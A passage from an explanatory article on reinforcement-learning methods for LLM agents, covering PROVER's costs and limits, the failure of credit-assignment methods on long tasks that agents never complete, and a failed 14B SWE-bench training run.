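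PROVER's lead also has limits. Jung and colleagues trained for 100 updates and measured the spread over three evaluations, not over repeated training runs. The largest judge they tried, GPT-5.4, led to a lower average than the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, which may reflect variation between training runs. Rollout budgets were equal, but PROVER took more time. For the larger model, its updates took 10% longer than GRPO's on ALFWorld and 62% longer on the search task, and the judge cost another 4 to 11 cents per update.

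### Tasks that the agent never completes

Zhang notes that researchers have evaluated finer-credit methods mainly on attempts of 5 to 30 turns, while software agents routinely take 50 to 100 or more. At that length, an agent may fail every attempt, which leaves these methods with nothing to learn from. GiGPO compares returns that are all zero, HCAPO has no successful outcome to add to the prompt, and PROVER skips the group of attempts.

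Verma encountered this kind of limit when training a 14-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench. Training collapsed at first, and after several rounds of fixes it was stable, but the model still did not learn. Verma concluded that a model of this size could not solve bugs spread across a whole software project, and switched to on-policy distillation from a stronger model.
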